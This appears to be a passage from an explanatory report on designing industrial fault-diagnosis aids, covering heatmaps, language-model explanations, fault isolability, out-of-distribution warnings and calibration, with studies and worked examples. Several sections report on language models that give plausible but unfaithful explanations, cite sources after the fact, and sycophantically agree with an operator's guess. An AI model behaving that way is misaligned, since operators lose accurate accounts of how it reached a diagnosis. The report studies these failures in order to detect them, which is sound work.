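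The results of the two experiments are compatible. The circuit board aid was rarely wrong, and correct highlights were very helpful in the chocolate experiment too. But without a count of misplaced heatmaps, the factory results cannot show whether experienced workers would have searched outside the highlighted areas when the heatmap was wrong.

The benefit of heatmaps may not depend much on expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit board task with laypeople recruited online, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, so much of the benefit may come from knowing where to look.

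Heatmaps were less useful for recognising the aid's errors when the images were harder to judge. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those with Grad-CAM heatmaps had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those without, mainly because they accepted more of the correct predictions. But they overruled only 50.8% of the wrong predictions, while the group without heatmaps overruled 57.7%. A close look usually settles whether a component is missing, but a marked shadow on an X-ray may remain ambiguous.

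### Tasks that highlights suit

Müller's review covers 68 user studies of highlights computed from real neural networks. Of the 47 that included a comparison without highlights, 55.3% had at least one result showing a benefit, 29.8% had at least one showing harm and 70.2% had at least one showing no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study could have several results.

The benefits were most consistent when people examined the aid itself for hidden biases. Suppose all the training pictures of faulty moulds came from the night shift, when a lamp was reflected in one corner. The network might learn to recognise the reflection instead of the faults. Highlights in that corner would alert an engineer to the problem before the plant started using the aid. Highlights would be less helpful if the network confused fractures with scratches, because it would respond to the same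 area whichever of the two it identified.

Highlights rarely helped people classify images themselves, and only when the aid was right. But in training, people who saw highlights while learning to distinguish similar categories were better at classifying new images afterwards. A plant could similarly use highlights to teach seasonal workers what faults look like.

Müller concludes that highlights suit tasks that consist mostly of finding the right place. Spotting a fracture among 81 bars is one example. Her review contains no usable evidence on tasks of this kind, because she excluded simulated aids and the available studies of target detection did not separate the effect of the highlights from that of the aid itself. She draws instead on older research into visual cues, for example in airport screening.

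Highlights are less suitable for finding the cause of a fault. A bar may break in the same place whether the belt was soiled or the filling had the wrong temperature. The aid should therefore also show what it recognised in the marked area, for instance with similar pictures from its training data. All the studies that compared this combination with highlights alone found the combination more helpful. However, researchers often design such studies to show the advantages of their new method. Only six of the 68 studies involved experts in the subject of the images.

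### Reasons written by language models

A written explanation can include both the suspected cause and the evidence for it. *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation* (2026) describes a system for testing car electronics in which one network detects anomalies and a language model then identifies the fault, its location and the signals that support the diagnosis. For a battery fault, the model's explanation refers to the battery's voltage signal. According to the paper, such explanations help engineers assess whether plausible evidence supports the diagnosis.

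Other assistants interpret the results of separate diagnostic software. *Industrial Tokenization for LLM-Based Health Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a gearbox whose signal was badly distorted, although the software reported no fault. The language model had to explain whether the gearbox could be considered healthy. The example shows that this arrangement is feasible, but it doesn't measure how often the model is right.

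A language model can also make a good diagnosis worse. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, data from 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant. The models identified the right condition in 64.67% of cases on their own and in 77.43% when they also received a small specialist classifier's diagnosis, but the classifier alone was right in 83.33%.

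Most of the loss came from cases where the language models did not adopt the specialist's correct diagnosis. The models still answered incorrectly in 140 of the 295 cases where only the specialist was right. They abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 99 cases where only they were right at first. Telling the models to weigh both sources without deferring to either did not help. Kim chose a specialist that made enough errors for the comparison, so the size of the gap may differ at other plants. Even so, an operator should be able to see the specialist's diagnosis separately, because the language model may have replaced it with a worse one.

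In 14 of the 15 cases where a model changed a correct answer in Kim's experiment, the new answer was the specialist's wrong label. If asked for reasons, the model could have produced an explanation that cited a few unusual readings but omitted the label that changed its answer.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to people. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) uses this distinction and cites earlier experiments in which features inserted into a prompt biased the models' written reasoning. Reader ratings, such as the five-point scores for the equipment assistant in *Intelligent Manufacturing Support*, cannot establish faithfulness because readers see only the text.

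The two can diverge because a language model produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before. If the model states the diagnosis first, it then writes reasons that fit that diagnosis, and these need not describe the calculations behind it. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the diagnosis but need not determine it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that models may give misleading reasons because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. For example, if an operator types "probably the belt again", the assistant might agree and cite the motor current.

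### Testing whether the stated reason mattered

One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to add a piece of information to the prompt and see whether the answer changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) holds that the explanation should mention the added information if and only if it changed the decision. The correlation, over many cases, between the information's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation measures how faithful the explanations are.

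Suppose engineers add the note "belt cleaned this morning" to 100 fault descriptions, and it changes the diagnosis in 20. Two assistants might mention the note as follows:

| | Mentions when the note changed the diagnosis | Mentions when it did not | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0 |
| Assistant B | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0.66 |

Assistant A mentions the note more often and may seem more thorough, but its explanations give no information about whether the note mattered.

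Explanations may be least faithful when the model is wrong, which is when operators need them most. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' explanations were fluent but relatively weak in faithfulness, and sometimes even less faithful when the answer was wrong. The task differs from fault diagnosis, but an aid that retrieves past cases also has to judge whether two descriptions match.

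The study found that separate explanation methods, applied after the model has answered, were substantially more reliable but took much more computing time. To reduce that time, it used the model's own explanation to guide the search. On a production line, software could remove only the readings that the assistant named, one at a time, and rerun the diagnosis after each removal. If the assistant receives 52 readings and names three, this takes three extra runs instead of 52.

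If speed and motor current carry the same information, removing either may leave the diagnosis unchanged even though the model used both. A diagnosis can also change by chance, so Kim repeated each original prompt without new information to measure how often this happened. Engineers testing an assistant should do the same. Operators have no time to run these tests during a two-minute stop, so the software would have to run them automatically or engineers would have to run them in advance.

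### Citations to manuals and past cases

Many assistants retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. *FactoryLLM* (2026), for example, is a test environment for assistants that search the manuals of several connected machines, such as a transport robot and the software that manages its fleet. A citation does not necessarily show where an answer came from, because the model may have produced the answer first and found a suitable page afterwards. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the document causally influenced the statement.

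An experiment in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) suggests that citing after the fact is common. The researchers planted statements in retrieved documents and checked whether the language model Command R+ would cite those documents. It cited 57% of the altered documents that it had previously judged relevant but had not cited.

Command R+ is an old model, but newer work has found the problem too. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reports that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions drawn from Wikipedia. Training that rewarded models for correct answers did not lower the rate. The tests were run on free computing services, which limited the size of the models, so the largest current models may behave differently.

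An unfaithful citation can still be useful. If a manual lists a clogged filter as the meaning of an error code, the operator can act on this even if the model found the page only after choosing its answer. The citation is good evidence about the machine, but it doesn't show whether the aid took everything relevant into account or would have given the same answer without the manual.

### What an operator can check

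An operator can compare several parts of a written explanation with something outside the text:

| Part of the explanation | What the operator can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Motor current is 2.6 amperes" | The live reading, its time and the sensor's state | Whether the current determined the diagnosis |
| "See page 48 of the manual" | Whether the page supports the claim and covers this machine | Whether the same cause is present today |
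| "Same fault as on 3 May" | The original record, the product and whether the remedy worked | Whether today's fault has the same cause |
| "I mainly relied on the motor current" | Nothing during the stop | Whether this is true |

The software can make the first three checks easier. It can insert the reading directly from the control system instead of letting the language model copy the number. It can also open the manual at the cited passage and show the original case record beside the model's summary. If a cited page or case does not exist, the software can detect this before the operator sees the text.

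The reliability of a past case depends on how accurately it was recorded. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tests an assistant by comparing its diagnoses with human analysts' notes. The grading instructions describe cable and sensor faults as virtually indistinguishable. If an assistant confidently names a cable fault because a similar case had one, the operator should ask how anyone ruled out a sensor fault.

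Explanations that include a physical prediction offer a stronger check. In one of Kim's bearing examples, a defect in the outer ring should produce vibrations at 107.3 hertz, and the measured peak was at 108.4 hertz. Someone who sees both numbers can judge how well the diagnosis fits. This kind of evidence also made most of the language models in that test less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis when given wrong advice.

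Leaving the diagnosis to a physical model also allows such checks. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024), software compares sensor data with equations for mass, momentum and energy, and a language model only explains the result. An operator can work out which symptoms the suggested fault should cause and compare them with the observed ones, without needing the language model to report its own workings. But a match cannot rule out a different fault with the same symptoms, and few packaging lines have such complete physical models.

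People may not make these checks. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied 77 people working with a chatbot whose answers contained plausible errors. Those who adopted fewer errors tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently after verifying the answer. Careful people may behave this way anyway, so the result doesn't show that prompting everyone to check would work equally well.

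Operators may also want to question the source of an explanation. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a user study at a detergent factory, where an assistant used manuals and reports of past problems to answer questions. Workers found it easy to use but still preferred to learn from human experts when possible. An experienced colleague can often point to the evidence at the machine.

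A failed check can refute the assistant's reason without refuting its diagnosis. If the assistant diagnoses a soiled belt because the motor current is high, and the current turns out to be normal, the belt may still be soiled. Participants in the chocolate experiment seem to have missed this distinction when they found the marked bar intact and stopped searching.

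## Stating what the aid cannot measure or does not know

A decision aid can display its readings, weights and reasons correctly and still miss the cause of the fault. The sample message by Müller and colleagues warns of two gaps, the filling temperature that nobody can measure and the unknown effects of air moisture. The aid should also warn operators that the present situation may be unlike anything in the data behind the model, and that the true cause may be missing from the aid's list.

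| Limit | Example | What the operator may add | What engineers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor has no sensor | Temperature of the filling | A rough sign, such as a soft filling | Measure the factor or something it affects |
| A measured factor has an unknown effect | Air moisture | Experience of humid days | Run trials |
| The situation lies outside the model's data | First run of a new chocolate | The fact that the product is new | Detect unfamiliar inputs and collect new data |
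| The cause is not on the list | Cardboard dust on a belt | The cause itself | Add it to the list |

Production records may not show how humidity affects faults. If humid days are nearly always hot, a year of data may show more faults on those days but not whether humidity or heat caused them. The plant would need trials that change one and hold the other steady. Until then, displaying humidity could do harm, because people often rely on conspicuous cues that have no predictive value.

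Some operators may not know why a missing factor matters, so Müller and colleagues suggest that the aid also describe the possible consequence, such as bars cracking when the filling and coating differ in temperature.

### Causes that no algorithm can tell apart

Two faults are isolable from each other if the available signals differ between them. If both produce the same pattern, no algorithm using only those signals can tell them apart. Suppose an aid on the chocolate line receives a count of broken bars, camera images of their undersides and the vacuum pressure, but has no connection to the conveyor motor.

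| Possible cause | Broken bars | Undersides | Vacuum | Motor current (not connected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soiled conveyor belt | Many | Flat | Normal | High |
| Filling at the wrong temperature | Many | Flat | Normal | Normal |
| Hollow bottoms | Many | Hollow | Normal | Normal |
| Lost vacuum | Many | Flat | Low | Normal |

The aid can recognise hollow bottoms and lost vacuum, but a soiled belt and a wrong filling temperature look the same to it. Suppose that soiled belts cause 30% of faults and wrong filling temperatures cause 10%. If many bars break while the undersides are flat and the vacuum is normal, the probability of a soiled belt is

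0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75,

which leaves 25% for the filling. These figures reflect only how common the two causes are. A larger neural network or a thousand more readings of the same three signals would not change them. They would change if the causes became more or less common. In a week with three times as many filling problems, for instance, the split would be 50% to 50%.

Now suppose the operator breaks a bar open and the filling feels soft. This is not a temperature measurement, but it is a useful cue if a soft filling is nine times as likely when the filling temperature is wrong as when the belt is soiled. The odds of a soiled belt were 3 to 1, and the new cue changes them to

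3 × 1/9 = 1/3.

The probabilities are now 25% for the belt and 75% for the filling, so one touch has reversed the diagnosis. This assumes that the nine-to-one ratio holds under present conditions. On a hot day, fillings might be soft whatever the cause of the fault, and the cue would be weaker evidence.

An aid that did not list the filling as a possible cause would do much worse, because a soiled belt would be the only listed cause that fits the pattern and the aid would report it with certainty. Even if the operator entered the soft filling as an observation, the aid would have no other cause to suggest.

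### Where to add sensors

Connecting the motor current would solve the problem in the table. An aid that always names the more likely cause misdiagnoses every filling fault, and these make up one fault in ten. With a reliable current reading, the aid could identify them by elimination, although it still could not measure the filling's temperature. Elimination works only if the list of causes is complete, because the aid would also attribute broken bars to the filling when an unlisted cause broke them without raising the current.

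Before buying sensors, engineers can work out which faults a given set would let them tell apart. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020) uses structural analysis, which is based on which variables appear in each equation of a model. A fault is detectable if its equation belongs to a part of the model with more equations than unknowns. It can be isolated from a second fault if this is still true after the engineer removes the second fault's equation.

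For example, suppose one counter registers A bars leaving the moulding unit and another registers C bars arriving at the packaging machine. If n bars pass the midpoint, and the line loses f₁ bars before it and f₂ bars after it, then

n = A − f₁ and C = n − f₂.

Normally the line loses no bars, so the count at its start, A, should equal the count at its end, C. If A is 1,000 and C is 980, the line has lost 20 bars, but the aid cannot tell which half lost them because the two counts give only the total loss. Adding a counter, B, at the midpoint lets the aid check each half separately. If B is also 1,000, the line lost the bars in the second half.

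*Structural Systems Theory* (2020), a review, describes how this kind of analysis can determine the minimum number of extra sensors and what they should measure. But in *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023), adding sensors to the existing design did not separate any more faults. When the analysis then started from a design with fewer sensors, the best possible separation could be achieved by measuring only the position of each of the three hydraulic cylinders and the pressure in one of its two chambers.

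If a plant has fewer sensors than places where a fault can occur, the aid can at least identify the area where the fault is. *Thermal Fault Detection and Localization Framework for Large Format Batteries* (2021) divides a battery into zones with one sensor each. Similarly, on a chocolate line with four conveyor belts and two current sensors, the aid could report that one of two belts is soiled, and the operator would check both.

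### Situations unlike the training data

A classifier can be extremely confident about situations that never occurred in its training data. Suppose an aid calculates the probability of a soiled belt from the motor current I, in amperes, as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(I − 2.3))).

The formula gives a 50% probability of a soiled belt at 2.3 amperes, 88% at 2.4 and 99.8% at 2.6. If a bearing seizes and the current reaches 4 amperes, the formula continues the trend and gives a probability of practically 100% for a soiled belt, although the training data contained no current above 2.7.

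A separate detector can compare the present readings with the training data and warn the operator if they differ too much. The comparison needs to include past faults, because a detector that used only data from normal production would flag every soiled belt as unfamiliar, and the warning would add nothing to the fact that the machine has stopped. In this example, a simple rule would be to give no diagnosis for currents above 2.7 amperes.

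Such detectors miss changes that do not show up in the readings. If the plant switches to a new kind of chocolate, for example, temperature and current may both stay within the familiar range while their relation to belt soiling changes. In this case, it is safer for the software to look up the product in the production plan and check whether the training data included it.

Detectors can also overlook one strange reading among many ordinary ones. For 50 uncorrelated readings, the distance T² is the sum of 50 squared deviations, measured in standard deviations, and averages about 50. Chance variation exceeds a limit of about 82 once in 370 times. A reading four standard deviations from its mean contributes 16 and the other 49 contribute about 49, so the total is typically about 65, well below the limit. Checking that reading alone would set off an alarm, but checking all 50 separately would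 produce more false alarms.

False alarms can outnumber correct warnings even with a fairly good detector. Suppose that 2% of stops involve an unfamiliar situation and the detector flags 80% of these, along with 5% of familiar situations. It would give correct warnings at 1.6% of stops and false ones at 4.9%, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be right. In a shift with 48 stops, the operator would see about three warnings, and on average fewer than one of them would be right.

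Such warnings can still help. In the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a note about an apartment's unusual combination of rooms improved people's price estimates. But the researchers chose the unusual apartments themselves, so participants did not have to deal with a detector's mistakes.

### How people treat missing information

Psychological research suggests that people often overlook missing information, so operators may not think of it without help from the aid. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) attribute part of people's overconfidence to this neglect in *Known Unknowns*. They cite a 1978 study in which people diagnosing why a car would not start neglected causes they did not know about.

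In one experiment, 254 university participants answered eight general knowledge questions with four options each. Those who received no special instructions were 61.1% confident on average but got 37.6% right, a gap of 23.5 percentage points. The gap was 15.5 points for those who first had to write down two pieces of missing information for each question. About half of the improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

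Another experiment, with 250 people and randomly drawn questions, gives clearer evidence. Listing unknowns reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.5 points to 0.8, almost entirely by lowering confidence. The gap fell from 15.3 points to 6.8 on topics where people were usually overconfident and hardly changed on other topics. This suggests that the exercise lowered confidence mainly where it was too high, although the difference between the two groups of topics was only marginally significant.

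It is not surprising that accuracy stayed the same, because people who notice a gap in their knowledge still lack the missing information. On a production line, the exercise would improve the diagnosis only if lower confidence led the operator to check something. Asking people for reasons that supported a different answer raised accuracy from 37.6% to 44.2% in the first experiment but did not raise it in the second.

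Walters and colleagues expect people to benefit from listing unknowns only if they know enough to recognise what is missing. An experienced operator may need only a short reminder to think of the filling. A seasonal worker who has never heard that a filling can crack a bar would not think of it, so the aid would have to name the factor and its consequence.

### Telling people what a model cannot observe

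Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of message directly in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. They asked 664 people to predict the prices of 24 houses with a model's help. Participants saw eight features of each house, but the model used only five, leaving out the rating of materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. With all eight features, its accuracy would have been 80.6% instead of 69.8%.

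One group received no information about these gaps, and another learned of them once at the start. A third group also saw the missing features highlighted for every house, with a suggestion to take them into account. All participants learned the true prices of the first 12 houses, and the researchers then measured their accuracy on the other 12.

| Group | Average improvement on the model's error |
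|---|---|
| No message | $17,466 |
| One message at the start | $15,560 |
| Message at the start and for every house | $20,226 |

People in all three groups did better than the model, but neither kind of message significantly improved accuracy over no message. The constant reminders did lead people with a lot of experience browsing houses to combine the model's prediction with the missing features more consistently. Without the reminders, some of these people largely ignored the model.

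The single message increased errors among the 492 less experienced participants, though the effect was small and only just statistically significant. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the message made these people distrust the model without showing them how to correct it. Constant reminders about specific features seemed to prevent this. On the chocolate line, "This aid has limitations" might similarly lead a new operator to reject good suggestions, while "Filling temperature not included" limits the doubt to certain faults.

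The messages may have made little difference because participants could discover the gaps themselves. They had only eight features to look at, and they could see from the true prices when the model was wrong. In their comments, 80% mentioned using at least one feature the model lacked. An operator may have far more data to consider and may never learn whether a suggestion was right. Messages could be more useful under those conditions, but the experiment did not test this.

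A missing feature may also matter less than it seems. Heating type predicted house prices well by itself, but adding it to the model would have improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because other features already contained most of that information. Someone who adjusts the model's prediction for heating may therefore count the same influence twice. The same could happen with a warm filling if the aid already uses the temperature of the production hall. Holstein and colleagues found no double counting, but nearly all the houses in the training phase had the same heating, so participants had little reason to adjust for it.

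Designers often cannot check for overlap between the effects of measured and unmeasured factors. If nobody has recorded the filling's temperature, designers cannot tell from data how much of its effect the hall temperature already captures.

### Using knowledge that the model lacks

Information that a model lacks can help people improve on its predictions. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, had people estimate the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Everyone saw the data the model used, such as each house's size and city. About half of the 101 participants in the analysis also saw a photograph of each house, which the model did not have.

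| | Average error without photographs | Average error with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| People with the model | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only people with photographs did significantly better than the model alone. This is encouraging because *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) notes that human-AI teams usually perform worse than the better of the two alone. The photographs led to this improvement even though people alone were much less accurate than the model. Likewise, an operator who is less accurate overall than the aid may be able to improve its suggestions with one relevant observation.

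But people used only a small part of what they could have contributed. If they had always chosen the better of their own estimate and the model's, the average error with photographs would have been $101,110, which is $61,970 less than the model's error. The actual reduction was $15,071, about a quarter as much. The experiment varied whether people had photographs, so it shows the value of extra information. It did not test the effect of telling people that the model lacked the photographs.

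In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted the demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, which increased the prediction error by 20% to 61%. Showing them which features the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even when the algorithm remained a black box. This is the strongest result here for showing operators what an aid leaves out.

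Averaging the aid's prediction with the operator's estimate causes errors in both directions. Suppose an aid predicts 10 kilograms of waste for the next hour, and the operator knows that damp packaging material will add 6. The operator estimates 16, but averaging gives 13, which is too low. On another day nothing is unusual, and the operator guesses 14. The average of 12 is too high, because the operator had no good reason to change the aid's prediction.

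The operator should instead start from 10 and add only what the aid does not include. In a further experiment, encouraging people to do this reduced the error by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves in simplified models that this leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors. A diagnostic aid could display the question "What have you noticed that is not listed here?" and leave the calculation to the software.

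Some of the missing information may be available elsewhere in the plant. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) found that information about the task environment helped people understand when the AI was wrong and reduced overreliance, but required more mental effort. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), from the same line of research, found that such information also helped people identify situations where the AI was wrong. The chocolate line's aid could therefore add "The filling unit stopped from 9:50 to 10:05" to its note about the filling temperature, which would give the operator a reason to suspect the filling today.

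### A permanent list or a timely note

Operators may quickly stop reading a list of limits that never changes. At Texas City, a high-level alarm stayed on for hours, and the operators disregarded it because they expected it. An operator on the chocolate line, with 48 stops a shift and 220 shifts a year, would see the same note about the filling more than 10,000 times a year. Holstein and colleagues showed their reminder for only 24 houses, so their study did not test whether people would still read it after a month.

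A full list may be more useful in training. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) compared ways of familiarising people with an AI partner in a game. Thirteen participants valued knowing the partner's strengths and weaknesses because it helped them divide the tasks. But eight of those who had learned about the partner from documentation needed one or two rounds before they could apply what they had read. Operators should therefore see the list before they need it during a two-minute stop.

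During production, the aid could show one of its limits only when knowing it might change the diagnosis. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) analyse when to show people additional information. They define the information's value as the expected error without it minus the expected error with it. If the software may show information only so often, they prove that it should choose the cases where this value is highest, and never those where it is negative.

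In the earlier example, a soiled belt had a probability of 75% and the filling 25%. Suppose the filling feels soft in 90% of filling faults and 10% of belt faults. Without a note, the operator cleans the belt and is right 75% of the time. If a note prompts the operator to open a bar and follow the result, the probability of a correct diagnosis is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.90.

The note is therefore worth 15 percentage points. If other signals had already lowered the probability of a filling fault to 5%, a soft filling would raise it to only 32%. The belt would still be the better guess, so following the note would only waste time. With these figures, opening a bar can change the diagnosis only if the probability of a filling fault is between 10% and 90% beforehand.

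To estimate the value from experience, the software needs to know how people decide with and without the information. A plant could collect such data by showing the note at a random half of the relevant stops. If the estimates are poor, selective display can be worse than never showing the note, but Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the increase in the error rate cannot exceed

√B × ε − λB,

where B is the share of cases in which the software shows the information, ε is the typical error of the estimated value and λ is the minimum estimated value for showing it. If the note appears at 25% of stops, ε is 10 percentage points and λ is 5, the error rate can rise by at most 3.75 percentage points.

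In two user studies, the researchers compared this method with letting people choose when to see a model's prediction. The method did better or about equally well, depending on the task. Its advantage may have been limited because people were less likely to follow predictions the software showed automatically than ones they had asked for. Operators might treat an automatic note the same way, although a note about a missing factor differs from a prediction.

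Selective display may also lead an operator who sees no note to conclude that the aid has taken everything into account. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies displays that highlight only some features. It proves that, for people who interpret the selection correctly, the best display for someone without private information also gives the best worst-case result when the designer does not know what else the person knows. But the worst case is a person who knows nothing extra, so the proof does not show which display would help an experienced operator most. A permanent link to the full list of limits would at least make clear that the aid has limits even when no note appears.

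These calculations cannot identify a cause that nobody has listed, but the aid can reserve some probability for one. Suppose that unlisted causes with the same pattern account for 2% of faults, compared with 30% for a soiled belt and 10% for the filling. Before any checks, the probability of an unlisted cause is about 5%, which is hardly worth a note. Now suppose the operator cleans the belt and the fault persists. If cleaning cures 90% of belt faults and no others, the probabilities become 20% for the belt, 67% for the filling and 13% for an unlisted cause. If the operator then opens a bar and finds the filling firm, as it would be in 90% of belt faults and unlisted faults but only 10% of filling faults, the probability of an unlisted cause rises to about a third. The aid should then show a note advising the operator to look for causes that are not on its list.

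## Showing one diagnosis, several, or a degree of confidence

When several causes fit the readings, designers must decide how much interpretation to leave to the operator. The aid can show only the readings, list a few possible causes or name the most likely one, and it can add a probability. For broken bars on the chocolate line, the screen might show "Motor current 2.6 amperes", "Soiled belt or wrong filling temperature" or "Soiled belt". The last message is the quickest to read, but it gives the operator no reason to consider the filling temperature.

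### Readings, one interpretation or three

Müller, Gögel and Bönsel (2020), in *Data or interpretations*, compared these options in a computer-based experiment on faults in a packaging machine. Some participants saw only sensor data, some saw the data with three possible interpretations, and some saw only the most likely interpretation. Before submitting a diagnosis, they could look up process parameters, one of which indicated the cause.

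Participants given a single interpretation checked the parameters thoroughly. They were the fastest when the interpretation was correct, but when it was wrong they were three times slower than participants who had only the data. The researchers had expected a wrong interpretation to slow down people who checked the parameters and cause errors among those who didn't. Participants with only the data worked inefficiently, while those with three interpretations did almost as well as those with a single correct one.

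The cost of a wrong suggestion determines how accurate an aid has to be to save time. Let a diagnosis from data alone take one unit of time, and one with a wrong suggestion three. Even if a correct suggestion reduced the time to zero, an aid that is right with probability p would save time on average only if

3(1 − p) < 1,

which means that it must be right more than two thirds of the time. If a correct suggestion halves the time, the threshold rises to 80%. People who often received wrong suggestions might learn to abandon them sooner, which would lower both figures.

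The success of showing three interpretations is harder to repeat on a real line, because one of the three was always right in the study. Participants who had ruled out two could accept the third. On a real line, the cause may be missing from the list, and an operator might then spend even longer ruling out three wrong suggestions than one. In the study, one of the parameters also always indicated the cause, so participants could settle every case by checking the parameters. The chocolate line has no such parameter for the filling temperature.

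Lists can still be worthwhile if they include the true cause much more often than a single suggestion does. Suppose an aid's first choice is right 70% of the time and its top three include the cause 92% of the time. Suppose also that diagnosis takes 0.5 units of time with a correct single suggestion, 0.6 with a list that includes the cause, and 3 with either display when the cause is missing. Diagnosis then averages 1.25 units with the single suggestion and 0.79 with the list. But the 3 units for a list without the cause is a guess, since the experiment contained no such list.

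Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested lists that could be wrong, although not for machine faults. They took questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, had low confidence, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but the 5.3-point gain where the model was wrong was not statistically significant. People mainly adopted good suggestions and seldom caught bad ones, so the packaging result may depend heavily on the list always being right.

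Müller, Gögel and Bönsel also found that highly processed information kept people from learning about the causes of faults. A seasonal worker who receives a finished diagnosis at every stop may become fast without learning what a high motor current means. When the aid is wrong, the worker will have little knowledge to add. A plant could have trainees diagnose faults from the readings themselves before the aid shows its interpretation, perhaps using recorded faults so that the exercise doesn't prolong a stoppage.

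### Ratings on past cases

An aid that retrieves past cases usually shows several, and its users may simply take the one with the best rating. Oehm and colleagues tested this with 40 students and a machine that presses flat cardboard into cups. After about 40 minutes of instruction, each student dealt with ten faulty cups. For each fault, a prototype aid offered five past cases, each with a description of the situation, a solution and a rating that an earlier operator had supposedly given.

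Half the students saw the ratings as graphics, like the stars in online shops, and half saw them in words. They could also open the machine settings for each case and compare them with the current ones. The case with the top rating of five points was right for eight of the faults. For the sixth and ninth faults, the settings differed in a way that ruled out that case's solution, so the students had to choose a case with four points.

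| | Graphic ratings | Verbal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Time per fault | 75.3 seconds | 72.8 seconds |
| Error rate | 14.4% | 16.3% |
| Use of additional information | 15.0 times | 14.4 times |

The researchers had expected the graphics to tempt students into accepting the top-rated case without checking, but none of these differences was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the format makes no difference. Only two faults per student tested for this effect, giving 80 decisions, of which about nine (11.3%) were wrong. With 40 decisions in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the graphics raised the error rate from about 11% to about 37%.

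Oehm and colleagues give further reasons for caution. The students had no time pressure or second task, and ten faults are too few for people to become used to a reliable aid. Most of the faults were too easy. Also, when the top-rated case was wrong, the right one was always rated second, so students who routinely checked the top two would find it.

The interviews afterwards showed larger differences between students than between formats. About half said they had considered only the top-rated cases (13 with graphics and 10 with words), and students who relied more on the aid looked at the additional information less often. Students who started with the aid were over 20% faster than those who first looked for the cause on the machine's control screen. But the students chose these strategies themselves, so the faster ones may have differed in other ways.

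A rating shows how well a solution worked in the past, but not whether the past situation matches the present one. The aid could compare the settings itself and show any difference next to the rating, for example "5 points, but at a different pressing force". Students in the experiment had to open the settings for each case to check for such differences.

### When a stated probability is calibrated

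Unlike five points, a probability has an exact meaning. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as calibrated if outcomes occur as often as the probabilities it gives them. If a calibrated aid reports a 75% probability of a soiled belt at each of 100 stops, the belt should be soiled at about 75 of them.

Calibration alone doesn't make an aid useful. If soiled belts cause 30% of faults, an aid that shows a 30% chance of soiled belts at every stop is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator diagnose the present fault. Good overall calibration can also hide poor calibration for one product, just as a single accuracy figure can hide poor results on caramel.

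The percentages from a neural network are often not calibrated in the first place. The network gives each cause i a raw score zᵢ and converts the scores with the softmax formula,

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 84%, 11% and 4%. The formula makes the results add up to 100%, but it doesn't compare them with how often the network is right. Training tends to widen the gaps between the scores, because a higher score for the correct cause improves the fit to the training examples even when the network already ranks that cause first. The top percentage may therefore be much higher than the network's accuracy on new cases justifies.

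Engineers can correct this with past cases that they kept out of training. In one common method, they divide all the scores by the same number, chosen so that the percentages fit those cases as well as possible. Dividing by 2 changes the example's percentages to 63%, 23% and 14%. The ranking stays the same, so the aid makes as many mistakes as before but shows less confidence in them.

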